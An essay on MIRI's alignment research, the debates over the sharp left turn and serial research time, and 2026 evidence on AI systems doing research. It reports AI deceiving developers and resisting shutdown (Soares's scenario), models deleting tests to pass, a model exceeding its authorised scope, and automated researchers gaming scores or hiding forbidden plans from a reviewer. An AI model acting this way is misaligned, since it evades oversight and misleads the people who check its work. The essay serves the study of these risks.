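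He was no more confident about his own next step. He had a few ideas, which he called stupid, for machine-learning experiments. They required a large project that published nothing and employed only people he could trust, and he knew of none. He suggested that working with five particular people at the AI company Anthropic, cut off from the rest of its staff, might be a start. He had lost hope in the designs of the 2017 program, but he still wanted to do research in the same secretive way.

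Yudkowsky thought almost everyone avoided the hard problems, partly because researchers like projects that they know will succeed and produce a paper. In his view, Christiano had real foundational ideas, all of them wrong, but with ten more people like him something might go right. He saw Chris Olah's attempts to see what happens inside neural networks as a path to something important, but expected them to achieve far too little, far too late. He credited people at MIRI with some useful notions "here and there", and his only example was Taylor's quantiliser. He thought more money would not obviously help, because it mostly paid for more low-quality work.

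According to MIRI's later summary, he thought the field had made almost no progress on alignment, and he had no promising idea for changing that. He thought no single miracle was likely enough to be worth betting on, so he recommended steps that would be useful in many scenarios, such as finding exceptional new researchers and persuading AI developers to publish less.

### Why not prove that a network is safe?

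One guest who gave his name, Steve Omohundro, was much more optimistic. He proposed that computers should run AI software only after checking a proof that it would stay within safe limits. Checking a proof takes little computation. A program of about 500 lines can quickly verify all 38,000 theorems in one large library of mathematics, and an early language model could already prove 56 percent of them by itself. Omohundro also mentioned interval arithmetic, which Soares had used as a model of what the 2017 program might achieve. He said it typically takes only about twice as much computation as ordinary arithmetic.

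Yudkowsky asked what the theorem would be. A trained network is a huge collection of numbers, and it is possible to prove that the rounding errors in its calculations are small. But nobody fears that rounding errors will kill people, and such a proof reveals nothing about what the system is trying to do. Omohundro answered that developers could state limits on behaviour instead. For example, they could describe the boundaries of a house precisely and prove that a robot butler will never leave it. He also expected more efficient and better controlled methods to replace existing networks fairly soon.

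Yudkowsky replied that even then, a machine would have learned its own representation of the world, with no comments to explain it and no exact match to human concepts or to reality. A proof about that representation might not prove that people would be safe. His objection is convincing for networks like today's, and it helps explain why the failure of the 2017 program mattered so much to MIRI. The program was looking for parts of cognition that people could understand. Omohundro's proofs have little to apply to without such parts, which might have allowed a theorem about the software to also be a theorem about what the AI would do.

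### The sharp left turn

Soares judged other people's plans by whether they dealt with a problem he calls the sharp left turn. In the post that introduced it, he predicts that at some point an AI's abilities will start to work well far outside the situations it trained on, but its good behaviour will not carry over.

He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI pursues objectives that the developers describe in English. It lets certain characters remove it from a game, avoids strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and answers moral questions as well as it answers others. The developers conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes general enough to master subjects such as physics and bioengineering. It still reasons accurately in these subjects, but it now tries to avoid shutdown and deceives the developers when that is useful.

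Soares expects this difference because many different tasks reward the same accurate ways of thinking, so training keeps pushing an AI towards them. An accurate thinker can have almost any goal, though, and nothing pushes it nearly as strongly towards the goal its developers had in mind. He does not assume that the AI rewrites its own code, since humans overtook other animals without rewriting their brains.

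Yudkowsky had given a similar argument in 2021. If developers trained a young AI to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 in a few special contexts, he expected that a much smarter version would work out from the rest of arithmetic that the answer is 4. He thought that training an AI not to manipulate people would fail in the same way, because its general skill at finding plans would lead it back to manipulation. A guest objected that this depends on the AI's goals, and that developers would probably notice such a serious fault while the AI was still weak. The comparison is doubtful on the first point, because any good reasoner will reject 2 + 2 = 5 whatever it wants, but will manipulate its makers only if it wants something they might prevent.

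Soares was pessimistic mainly because he thought almost nobody was working on the hard part of alignment. He said it was "flatly false" that he considered aligning an AI extraordinarily difficult, and compared the problem to mastering any other scientific field. He also wasn't asking for a guarantee, and would call an AGI safe if it had less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

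### Soares's survey of plans

Soares wrote most of his survey as short dialogues with imaginary versions of real researchers. He apologised in advance for misrepresenting them, and showed only a few of the dialogues to the researchers they portrayed. The survey is therefore good evidence of what Soares believed in 2022, but less reliable about the plans themselves.

One plan Soares discussed, which he associated with Owen Cotton-Barratt, was to train AI systems to be truthful so that people could ask an AI whether it was plotting against them. He compared this with building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, and thought nobody knew how to make even that goal survive the sharp left turn. Diamond is easy to describe as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement, whereas a definition of truthfulness has to account for what the listener believes and which simplifications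 are misleading. He therefore thought the plan assumed a solution to the diamond problem and added the harder problem of specifying truthfulness.

He gave more attention to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), an approach associated with Christiano. As developers train an AI, they also train a second system to report what the AI knows, including whether it has begun to think about deceiving them. They then use a third system to draw out the bad behaviour, so that further training can remove it. Soares saw two problems:

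1. The AI may gain its most important abilities without gradient descent, as humans gained most of their technology through culture and not through their genes. Gradient descent might then be too slow to correct it.
2. The AI may start to think in concepts that the second system cannot read. Someone who had scanned animal brains throughout evolution might have learned to decode vision very well, and would still have been lost when humans began to reason about abstract mathematics.

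If the second system does keep up, it must be highly capable too. Developers then need a way to keep it honest, so they face the same problem as with truthful AI. A defender of ELK replied that Soares's objection was too vague to be useful, because he had said little more than that the project might not succeed. The objection is also much stronger if the AI improves suddenly. If it improves in small steps, developers may be able to retrain the second system after each one.

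Soares did find some plans that addressed the right problem. John Wentworth suspected that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so very different minds will form similar ones. If mathematicians could describe the common format of these concepts, people might be able to find them inside an unfamiliar AI and choose which ones it should pursue. Soares doubted the central hypothesis but thought the plan would solve a large part of the problem if it worked. He also supported interpretability, research on understanding the inside of trained networks. But it could solve the hard part only if its tools kept working after the sharp left turn, the AI's design happened to be easy to aim, and the tools gave people a deep enough understanding to aim it.

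Soares published real correspondence about one of the plans. Stuart Armstrong, who had invented utility indifference, was now working on image classifiers. In his example, a classifier is trained on pictures of faces whose expressions always match a word written on them. It then sees a smiling face with the word "sad". Armstrong wanted the classifier to notice that its labels could refer to either the expression or the word, and to ask a person which one mattered. Soares called this a shallow idea that was worth using, but he did not see how it would help anyone aim a much more capable AI.

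Armstrong said that after many years he no longer expected the key insights to come from philosophy, mathematics or modelling, which had "(temporarily?) run their course". He thought practical experiments would now produce the theory. MIRI's leaders had also lost hope in much of their theoretical work, but they did not expect experiments on current systems to replace it.

Garrabrant and Kosoy were among the few people Soares thought were trying to solve the hard problems. At the pace of the previous decade, he expected research like theirs to take about a century to produce enough understanding to align an AI. He thought early breakthroughs might shorten that, as might having fifty people on such problems instead of three to six. He wrote that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent plans of this quality, he would start to think the odds might be good, even if he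 doubted each plan.

### Two thresholds for hope

Because of this pessimism, MIRI had two thresholds for ideas, which Bensinger described in late 2022. An idea needed to offer a "tiny scrap of hope" to get funding and a "significant amount of hope" to get MIRI's full effort. An idea that met only the first threshold could reach the second if other people worked on it and got surprisingly promising results.

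MIRI had treated the 2017 program as one of the significant hopes until late 2020. Bensinger thought that it might still be a long shot worth funding, like several other lines of research, but MIRI no longer knew of any research that it considered a significant hope. MIRI's leaders now put the best of their own and other people's research in the same group, so they did not necessarily think less of other people's research than of their own.

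### What the failure contributes to the argument

Together, these statements amount to an argument that no known approach to alignment deserves much hope:

1. Gradient descent produces systems that are too opaque for anyone to align once they are dangerously capable.
2. The one serious attempt at a transparent alternative did not work.
3. No other proposal deals well enough with the core difficulty, that abilities will carry over to new situations better than good behaviour does.
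4. Therefore no known path is likely to work.

The failure of the 2017 program directly supports only part of the second premise. It shows that MIRI's leaders stopped believing in one set of designs that outsiders have never seen. Others, including Omohundro and Kosoy, had different ideas for building AI on better foundations, so the word "one" is open to dispute.

Soares already believed the first premise in 2018, before the program failed, and it was a reason for starting the program. He defended it with the comparison to evolution and the argument about accurate thinking, neither of which depends on the program. The third premise depends on Soares's objections to each plan, and those objections depend heavily on the sharp left turn.

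If the program had succeeded, the second premise would have been false, and MIRI would have had a path to recommend. Its failure removed that hope but did not make any other approach less likely to work. MIRI's leaders became more pessimistic overall because they had never expected much from the alternatives.

### Replies from Christiano and others

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that many alignment projects made no progress on the key difficulties, and that no current plan had a particularly high chance of working without a lot of revision. But he expected researchers to be able to revise their plans.

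Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people must succeed on the first critical attempt, when a failure could be fatal. But he accused Yudkowsky of confusing this with the claim that people can learn nothing from experiments and failures before that attempt, which he rejected. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures, set standards for interpretability that they do not yet meet, and study deception in systems too weak to do much harm. Christiano thought people might build AGI without solving alignment, since nothing would force them to solve it first. He thought this made the problem much harder for institutions, but not much harder as a scientific problem.

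Christiano also disputed the sharp left turn, arguing that developers can keep training an AI as it gradually becomes more intelligent, so its good behaviour never has to survive one enormous change. He thought animal breeding was a better comparison than natural selection because developers, like breeders, can choose what they select for. He expected humans bred for friendliness to stay friendly throughout the present range of human ability, though the method might fail far beyond it.

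Christiano's objection to the way Yudkowsky dismissed research plans also applies to Soares's survey. A flaw in one version of a plan does not show that the plan is hopeless, because later researchers can choose a different version. For the same reason, Christiano considered MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility weak evidence that corrigibility was unworkable.

A mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research had privately written a similar list of disagreements. The student thought Yudkowsky slid from "alignment is hard" to "alignment is impossible to solve within our time limit", and from saying an approach did not obviously work to calling it doomed. This criticism is less fair to Soares, who said the problem was hard in an ordinary way and that too few people were working on it. But both men's conclusions depend on how much time is left. When a guest in 2021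 defended solving small problems first, Yudkowsky did not deny that this can work over decades. He suspected that the guest expected AGI to arrive later, and alignment to be easier, than he did.

Yudkowsky asked why the student had kept the list private. The student said that writing it up properly would have taken a lot of effort, and also mentioned a fear of looking like a self-important newcomer. Other commenters blamed Yudkowsky's manner, and said that people stop proposing plans when a respected figure tells them their ideas are worthless. If so, MIRI's leaders may have missed some good ideas, which weakens any claim about every known approach.

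Kosoy's review of the dispute was closer to MIRI's side. She agreed that opaque training was dangerous because it might produce an AI with its own goals, and thought people who understood how agents work could design one with a goal they knew how to specify. She argued that experiments are most useful when a theory explains how far their results apply, and that researchers have no such theory of deep learning. But she was more optimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because she had hope in her own research, and did not conclude that theory had failed. She thought people were very far from exhausting what they could learn from theory and existing algorithms. If she is right, the argument fails because its third premise is false.

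Kosoy had first described Yudkowsky as hoping to solve the problem on paper. Yudkowsky corrected her, saying he did not expect theory or experiments on weak systems to work. He thought humanity should stop and find ways to make people more intelligent before trying again.

### Evidence from the systems of 2026

By 2026 people could compare these arguments with AI systems far more capable than those of 2022. In about April, a LessWrong member who was not an alignment researcher reviewed Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* and concluded that events had supported Christiano's view. Companies were training models on huge numbers of short tasks and using them heavily in AI research, as Christiano had expected, and the models' abilities had not jumped suddenly. Models would take on an apparently endless range of tasks, and if someone changed their instructions halfway through, they followed the new ones without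 resisting. The reviewer argued that alignment methods only had to keep working through the small change from each model to the next, rather than work for every future system at once.

Others in the discussion thought this proved little, because the danger from an AI might stay near zero through many small improvements and then rise quickly, so that one version is harmless and the next cheats on its safety tests and escapes. Another commenter argued that Anthropic's own reports showed falling confidence in the alignment of its models, because its tests relied on the models being too weak to hide their misbehaviour. Participants also disagreed about whether models aimed to succeed at their tasks or only to appear successful. Earlier models had more often passed a software test by deleting it, which suggests that training had reduced the worst cases but had not necessarily changed the aim behind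 them.

The reviewer had also claimed that the predicted failures of corrigibility were not appearing in practice. That claim became harder to defend in September, when OpenAI shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is evidence against the claim that ordinary training had made such systems dependable. But OpenAI found the problem before release, which is the kind of learning from non-fatal failures that Christiano predicted. Reuters's report does not show whether the model had aims of its own or was just careless about its limits.

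In 2022 Soares said that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, because he expected AI systems to do better on many measures of alignment before the sharp left turn. He admitted that this was inconvenient, since people who doubted him might keep doubting until it was too late. He named some things that could change his mind, including a technical understanding of intelligence and AI systems passing certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. But he did not specify the levels, saying only that he hoped to recognise them when he saw them, so nobody can say whether the models of 2026 have already passed one.

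## 2022 to 2026: serial research time and shrinking timelines

Soares believed that only a handful of people were working on the hard part of alignment. In July 2022 he used a toy model of how long alignment research takes to explain why training and hiring more of them might not be enough.

### A thousand years of work

Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research, and that 900 of these can be divided into pieces that each take one person five years. Then 180 people could finish that part in five years. Soares thought it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people taking ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years come in four serial pieces of 25 years each, and adding people cannot shorten them.

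The four long pieces can run side by side. If N people all do the job correctly, the whole project therefore takes about 1,000/N years or 25 years, whichever is longer:

| Researchers | Time to finish everything |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 years |
| 20 | 50 years |
| 40 | 25 years |
| 184 | 25 years, with the shareable part done after 5 |
| 10,000 | 25 years |

Beyond forty researchers, adding people does not change the finishing date. Amdahl's law describes a similar limit in computing, where adding processors speeds up a program only until the steps that must run in order take up nearly all of the time.

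If AGI is 26 years away, forty people who start today will finish with a year to spare. Now suppose a new line of research would complete all 900 shareable person-years but also help companies build AGI two years sooner. The long pieces would still take 25 years and AGI would arrive after 24, so Soares called this trade "a death sentence". He was answering researchers who argued that work that made AI more capable was justified because it helped alignment even more. In his model, such work saves plentiful person-years but uses up scarce calendar time.

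Real dates are uncertain, so losing two years would lower the odds of success but not guarantee failure. Soares admitted that his actual view was more complicated than the model. One reader wanted him to estimate the size of the effect, since alignment researchers who work on capabilities might also do good by influencing the people who build AGI. The model also assumes that somebody starts on all four long pieces at once and never stops. Leaving one of them alone for two years does as much harm as bringing AGI forward by two years.

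### Why researchers may not add up

Soares thought that work close to the behaviour of existing systems could mostly be done in parallel, since many people can make observations at the same time. If researchers had AI systems they could understand and good tools for looking inside them, many people could divide up the study of a single artificial mind. He thought finding the right concepts was the serial part. His examples were Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, which he thought could hardly have happened without somebody retreating "to a mountain lair for a handful of years".

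Soares thought whole fields could also be slow. In his reading of the history of analysis, quantum physics and the mathematical study of proof, researchers often build on concepts that are slightly wrong. The next generation learns enough from them to understand the problem, and is young enough to find a completely different way of looking at it. If alignment needed three such rounds, he did not expect them to fit into five years, however much money and talent arrived once AGI looked close.

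In 2023 Soares added that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack", in the sense that a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. Someone with the skill and drive to pursue a promising direction usually pursued a new one. Yudkowsky and Christiano did not speed up each other's research, and Wentworth did not speed up either of them. Soares did not consider this a fault, because many fields begin with people wandering off in different directions. He thought that good assistants and practical support might roughly double the pace of one such researcher.

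This is harsher than the toy model, in which nine tenths of the work stacks perfectly. It also describes the field when it was very small. A commenter with experience of academia guessed that two competent researchers with similar interests have between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 200 chance of seeing a new problem the same way and getting on well enough to make each other more productive. At those odds, ten researchers (45 pairs) would probably include no match, while a hundred (4,950 pairs) should include about 5 to 25. If the guess is roughly right, the work failed to stack partly because there were so few people, and hiring would help more than Soares's experience suggested.

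### Where the 25 years come from

Soares chose the figure of 25 years for the example rather than deriving it, and remarked that it felt fast for three rounds of rethinking. In the same month, he estimated a century for research like Garrabrant's and Kosoy's, four times as long.

Historical examples don't give a better estimate, because the length of a serial task depends on which steps one includes. Einstein had the first idea for general relativity in 1907 and published the final equations in 1915, so his own part took eight years. But he needed geometry that Bernhard Riemann had introduced in 1854, and which his friend Marcel Grossmann showed him. Counting from Riemann's work gives 61 years. For alignment, nobody can list the steps to a theory before finding it.

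All of Soares's examples come from theoretical subjects. One reader pointed out that engineers can divide up their work much more easily, citing the rapid technical progress of wartime. A defender of Soares replied that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, but that a huge number of engineers could help once somebody had worked out how to align an AGI even in principle. The reply is fair if the theory has to come first, but Christiano and others deny that it does.

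Another reader thought the argument applied only if success requires a comprehensive theory. Developers might have a craft of alignment, meaning methods that work on present systems without anyone fully understanding why. They could use those systems to improve the craft before building more capable ones. This works only if the craft always stays ahead of the systems' capabilities, so it may require companies to hold back any system they cannot yet align. A third objection was that nobody knows in advance which research is the bottleneck. People may discover which problems are serial by doing work that looks shareable, in which case a strict preference for serial work would be a mistake.

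### Splitting a serial task, or shortening it

Participants in a LessWrong discussion were asked how researchers could divide up this kind of theoretical work. Nobody suggested a way to split a single chain of thought. Most of the ideas were ways to make one person faster, such as taking over their housework, keeping an expert on call to answer questions, or putting them in touch with others who could criticise their ideas. One participant hoped that researchers would become skilled at using AI models, and that someone would train models specifically to assist them. In the toy model, such measures help more than extra staff, because doubling the pace of the long pieces reduces 25 years to twelve and a half, and no amount of hiring can do that.

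The same participant proposed setting up a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, on the assumption that about 1 percent would succeed. The person who had asked the question objected that this did not really answer it, since each team's work would still be serial. But having many teams could make success much more likely, even if none of them works any faster. If a hundred teams each have an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent.

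The toy model leaves this out because it fixes the length of the path in advance. Some paths may be much shorter than others, and more people can try more of them, as Soares acknowledged in his survey of plans. The 63 percent figure is still too high, because teams that learn from the same few papers are likely to make the same mistakes.

### A clock that started in 2013

How much this matters depends on when AGI arrives. In autumn 2023 MIRI asked most of its researchers how many years away AGI was, using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. A majority said under ten years, and the median was 9. The mean was 14.6, raised by one answer of 52.

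Forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of AGI differ by more than twenty years. In late July, the Metaculus forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", a lower standard, and October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, which is six- to eightfold growth in a year. This suggests an early date, though a trend in task length is not itself a forecast of AGI.

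The Forecasting Research Institute published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records. These dates are later partly because the institute's definition of AGI requires AI to do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

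As an illustration only, suppose that Soares's 25 years began at the start of 2013, the year MIRI made mathematical research its main focus. They would end at the start of 2038:

| Forecast | Date | When the 25 years end |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2028 | about 9 years too late |
| MIRI poll, median | autumn 2032 | about 5 years too late |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 | about 5 years too late |
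| MIRI poll, mean | spring 2038 | a few months early |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047 | about 9 years early |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 | about 12 years early |

Even if everyone accepts the toy model, then, the theory would arrive too late on some current forecasts and in time on others. The result also depends on the starting date. Counting every year since 2013 is generous, because MIRI moved much of its effort to other research in 2017. Counting from July 2022, the theory would be ready in mid-2047, about when the superforecasters expect AGI. If the theory needs a century, it will be late on every forecast in the table.

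By 2023, Soares and Yudkowsky preferred the alternative of halting AI progress while people find ways to increase human intelligence, but this also takes serial time. One optimistic reader of the toy model thought highly enhanced adults could exist in 30 years, and noted that running pregnancies in parallel does not make them shorter.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI could also do some of the research. At the end of 2026, the imaginary clock that started in 2013 would have 11 years left. Researchers would have to work about twice as fast from then on to finish by October 2032, or about seven times as fast to finish by August 2028.

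In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI systems can do one kind of alignment research. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing tests can measure, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it. After another AI checked the code, the copy trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The copies could build on each other's results through a shared forum and a ranking.

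A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, combined across several tests so that failing to improve on even one test gave a score of zero. The best methods improved all ten behaviours, did better than the untrained model on tests the AI researchers had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the AI. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Surprisingly, the AI did no better when it started from a human idea.

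These AI researchers combined their efforts better than the human researchers Soares described. In a test on giving in to users, removing the shared forum reduced the improvement from 23.3 to 17.1 percent, though each version was run only once. But they cooperated partly by doing much the same thing. On that problem, 98 percent of their methods used one basic approach, which was already prominent in the literature.

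The experiment is good evidence that AI can soon do much of the work in Soares's 900 shareable years. Each attempt took half an hour to train and produced a score that showed whether the result had improved. Chen and colleagues contrast this with problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, for which no such score exists. They also warn that serious failures may appear only during tasks that last for days. Alignment research would then get slower feedback than capabilities research and could fall behind it even if AI did both.

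### Two papers that their judges rejected

The serial part of alignment needs people who can tell that they have been thinking about a problem the wrong way. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and further credit for computing. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results.

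The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the original researchers' own, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterward. Over dozens of rounds of review, AI reviewers told them their papers were not good enough and identified many of the faults the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats. Each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

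Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Both companies have since released stronger models. Still, these agents were weakest at the skills that Soares's long pieces seem to require. More copies of such an agent would probably give up on the same good ideas.

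### Hundreds of proofs

Mathematics is the most encouraging case for anyone who hopes AI can do MIRI's kind of theory. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an unnamed internal model. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that they solved 377 open questions, while other outlets counted 372. The model solved fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. OpenAI said an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the company also said nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thought people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model.

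In less than 24 hours, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 42 percent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expected most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but thought some would contain serious mistakes.

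If most of these results hold up, some problems that had occupied people for years took only hours of machine time. This weakens the idea that a hard theoretical problem must take decades because it would take humans that long. But each of the 377 questions was already stated precisely, or the model could state it using existing mathematical concepts. Scientific American reported that two of OpenAI's most exciting results from August relied on ideas in recent human papers without citing them properly. A model working on alignment would have a much smaller literature to draw on.

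MIRI also wanted its research to make people less confused, and a proof that nobody understands does not do this. In September, OpenAI's AI produced a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the solution was technically correct but had learned very little from it. One said the paper "is not written for humans". Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, worried that publishing solutions in bulk cuts out the later work through which a proof normally leads to new knowledge.

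Logical induction shows where such a model might have helped MIRI. The difficult step was realising that no efficient trader should be able to exploit a reasoner's probabilities. Once Garrabrant and colleagues had written down that criterion, working out its consequences was a precise mathematical problem of a kind that an AI might now solve in an afternoon. Theorists propose a definition, find out what is wrong with it and propose a better one, and AI could make the middle step much shorter. An AI that checked mathematics well might have found the mistake in Harms's formula for corrigibility on the first day.

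Many mathematicians already use AI alongside their own work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25 percent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April, and 6 percent credited AI with a substantial contribution. If alignment theorists gain as much from AI as mathematicians do, they might double their pace, as the 2032 forecasts require. The sevenfold increase needed for 2028 would probably require AI to find good definitions as well.

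### Can a million AI researchers work at once?

If companies automate research, they will be able to run an enormous number of AI researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that most economic models exaggerate how much this would speed up technology. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that discover the same algorithm are hardly better than one. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

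He identifies two limits. First, some experiments have steps that must happen in order, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not make any one of them finish sooner. Second, researchers have to share what they learn and avoid repeating each other's work. AI systems can exchange code and records much more easily than people can, but copies of one model tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. The AI researchers that nearly all chose the same training method are a small example of this shared bias.

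Whether AI progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly people, or AI systems, get better at coordinating research. If coordination improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, progress could keep accelerating as the usual models predict. If it improves somewhat more slowly, the acceleration still happens but takes longer. If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary growth, automation makes progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell doesn't claim to know which of these is right. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time and measuring when the extra agents begin to duplicate work.

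Trammell is writing about AI capabilities, so the limits he describes could help alignment as much as harm it. The same limits that stop a million AI researchers from finishing a theory quickly might also stop them from building a much more powerful AI quickly, which would leave more time for the theory. One of Soares's readers had asked whether building AGI also requires long stretches of serial work. If companies can build it mostly by scaling up existing methods, it requires few, and the limits will slow alignment more. But pure theory needs fewer long experiments than machine learning does, so faster thinking might help theory more.

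### Who checks the work?

Yudkowsky's main objection to all of this is that people could not check the results. In *AGI Ruin* he argued that humans could not check any AGI output capable of saving the world before they used it. If people cannot tell good alignment research from bad, training an AI on their judgements will teach it to write research that looks good. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises the related danger that flawed human judgement can let an AI's errors through on tasks that are hard to supervise.

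The two rejected papers give a little support to Christiano's view that checking work is easier than producing it, since the graders were confident in their verdicts. But the graders knew what to look for because they had spent months on the same questions and had already answered them, and the agents' papers were plainly poor. It would be much harder to judge an excellent-looking paper on alignment, which no human has solved, especially if its author wanted to mislead people.

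Some AIs that do research already try to mislead the systems that check them. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the AI resubmitted the same model to get a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating affected the final results. Chen and colleagues warn that their AI was not trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that pursued high scores harder might tamper with the tests.

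Formal proof only partly avoids the problem. A computer can check a proof in Lean, so readers don't need to trust whoever wrote it, but someone still has to confirm that the statement in the code means what people think it means. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen still thought the code probably contained a genuine solution. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

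In that case mathematicians agreed on the question, since a prize committee had published it in 2000. They have had more trouble with OpenAI's 1,147-page manuscript on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. The company said it had proved the theory exists. The critic Peter Woit, in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, denied that this solves even half of the official problem and saw few of the new ideas a solution needs. Alignment theorists would have this kind of dispute more often, because they haven't agreed on what question a proof should answer. A computer could confirm that an agent meets all five of the 2015 requirements for accepting shutdown, but people would still have to decide whether such an agent was safe.

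## 2023 to 2026: the end of the Agent Foundations team and what became of its work

MIRI's leaders gave up on finishing the theory in time well before AI systems could prove hundreds of theorems. They made policy and communications their main work in 2023, and Bourgon explained the change in 2024, soon after he became chief executive.

Until then, MIRI had hoped more for a technical solution than for an international agreement to halt AI, even though it saw little technical progress. It changed its mind for two reasons. It lost more of its hope in technical solutions, partly because OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected. It also found the public surprisingly willing to listen. An article in which Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most visited page on Time magazine's website for a week. The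 heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement about the risk of extinction. When Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, Chuck Schumer opened it by asking everyone how likely they thought a doomsday was.

Bourgon still thought that policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of. He also said that MIRI would continue its alignment research and expand its research team, but within six months MIRI had parted with the Agent Foundations team.

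One person at MIRI dissented in a footnote to Bourgon's announcement. The dissenter supported some policy work in the short term, but thought MIRI was best at research and should keep devoting a substantial share of its effort to it. They thought some of this research could support regulation, for example by using the team's experience with theory to develop safety standards. They also expected that convincing AI companies and scientists would achieve more over the next one to three years than new laws would.

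MIRI did take up technical work that supports regulation. One paper on MIRI's *Research* page argues that testing an AI can establish a lower limit on its abilities but never an upper one. But this research addresses how to control AI development and leaves open how to align AI.

### Smarter people first

Yudkowsky and Soares had another reason to expect little from current alignment research, since they wanted people to enhance their own intelligence first. One possible method was uploading, or running a copy of a human brain as software.

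Bourgon credited Soares with proposing this as an alternative to building AGI from scratch. After a halt, regulators might find it very hard to tell when a new AI design had become safe enough to continue. Soares's alternative largely avoids this difficulty because its risks are much lower and its criteria for success are clearer.

Readers of the announcement were less sure about the risks. One argued that even the kindest person could accidentally destroy everyone after millions of subjective years with superhuman powers. Another replied that an uploaded human would still think much more like other people than an AI trained by gradient descent would, and might become better at avoiding mistakes. A third objected that uploading was many decades away while dangerous AI was probably only a few years away. If so, the plan needs a decades-long halt to AI development, and somebody still has to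 solve alignment afterwards.

### The decision of June 2024

MIRI said in its newsletter that before parting with Garrabrant's team, its leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's legal sponsorship with its own restricted funding, as they had done with a project called AI Impacts. They decided that separating made the most sense.

MIRI does not seem to have done this for lack of money. It had received enough funding in 2020 and 2021 to go six years without a fundraiser, and it expected to end 2025 with about $10 million in reserve.

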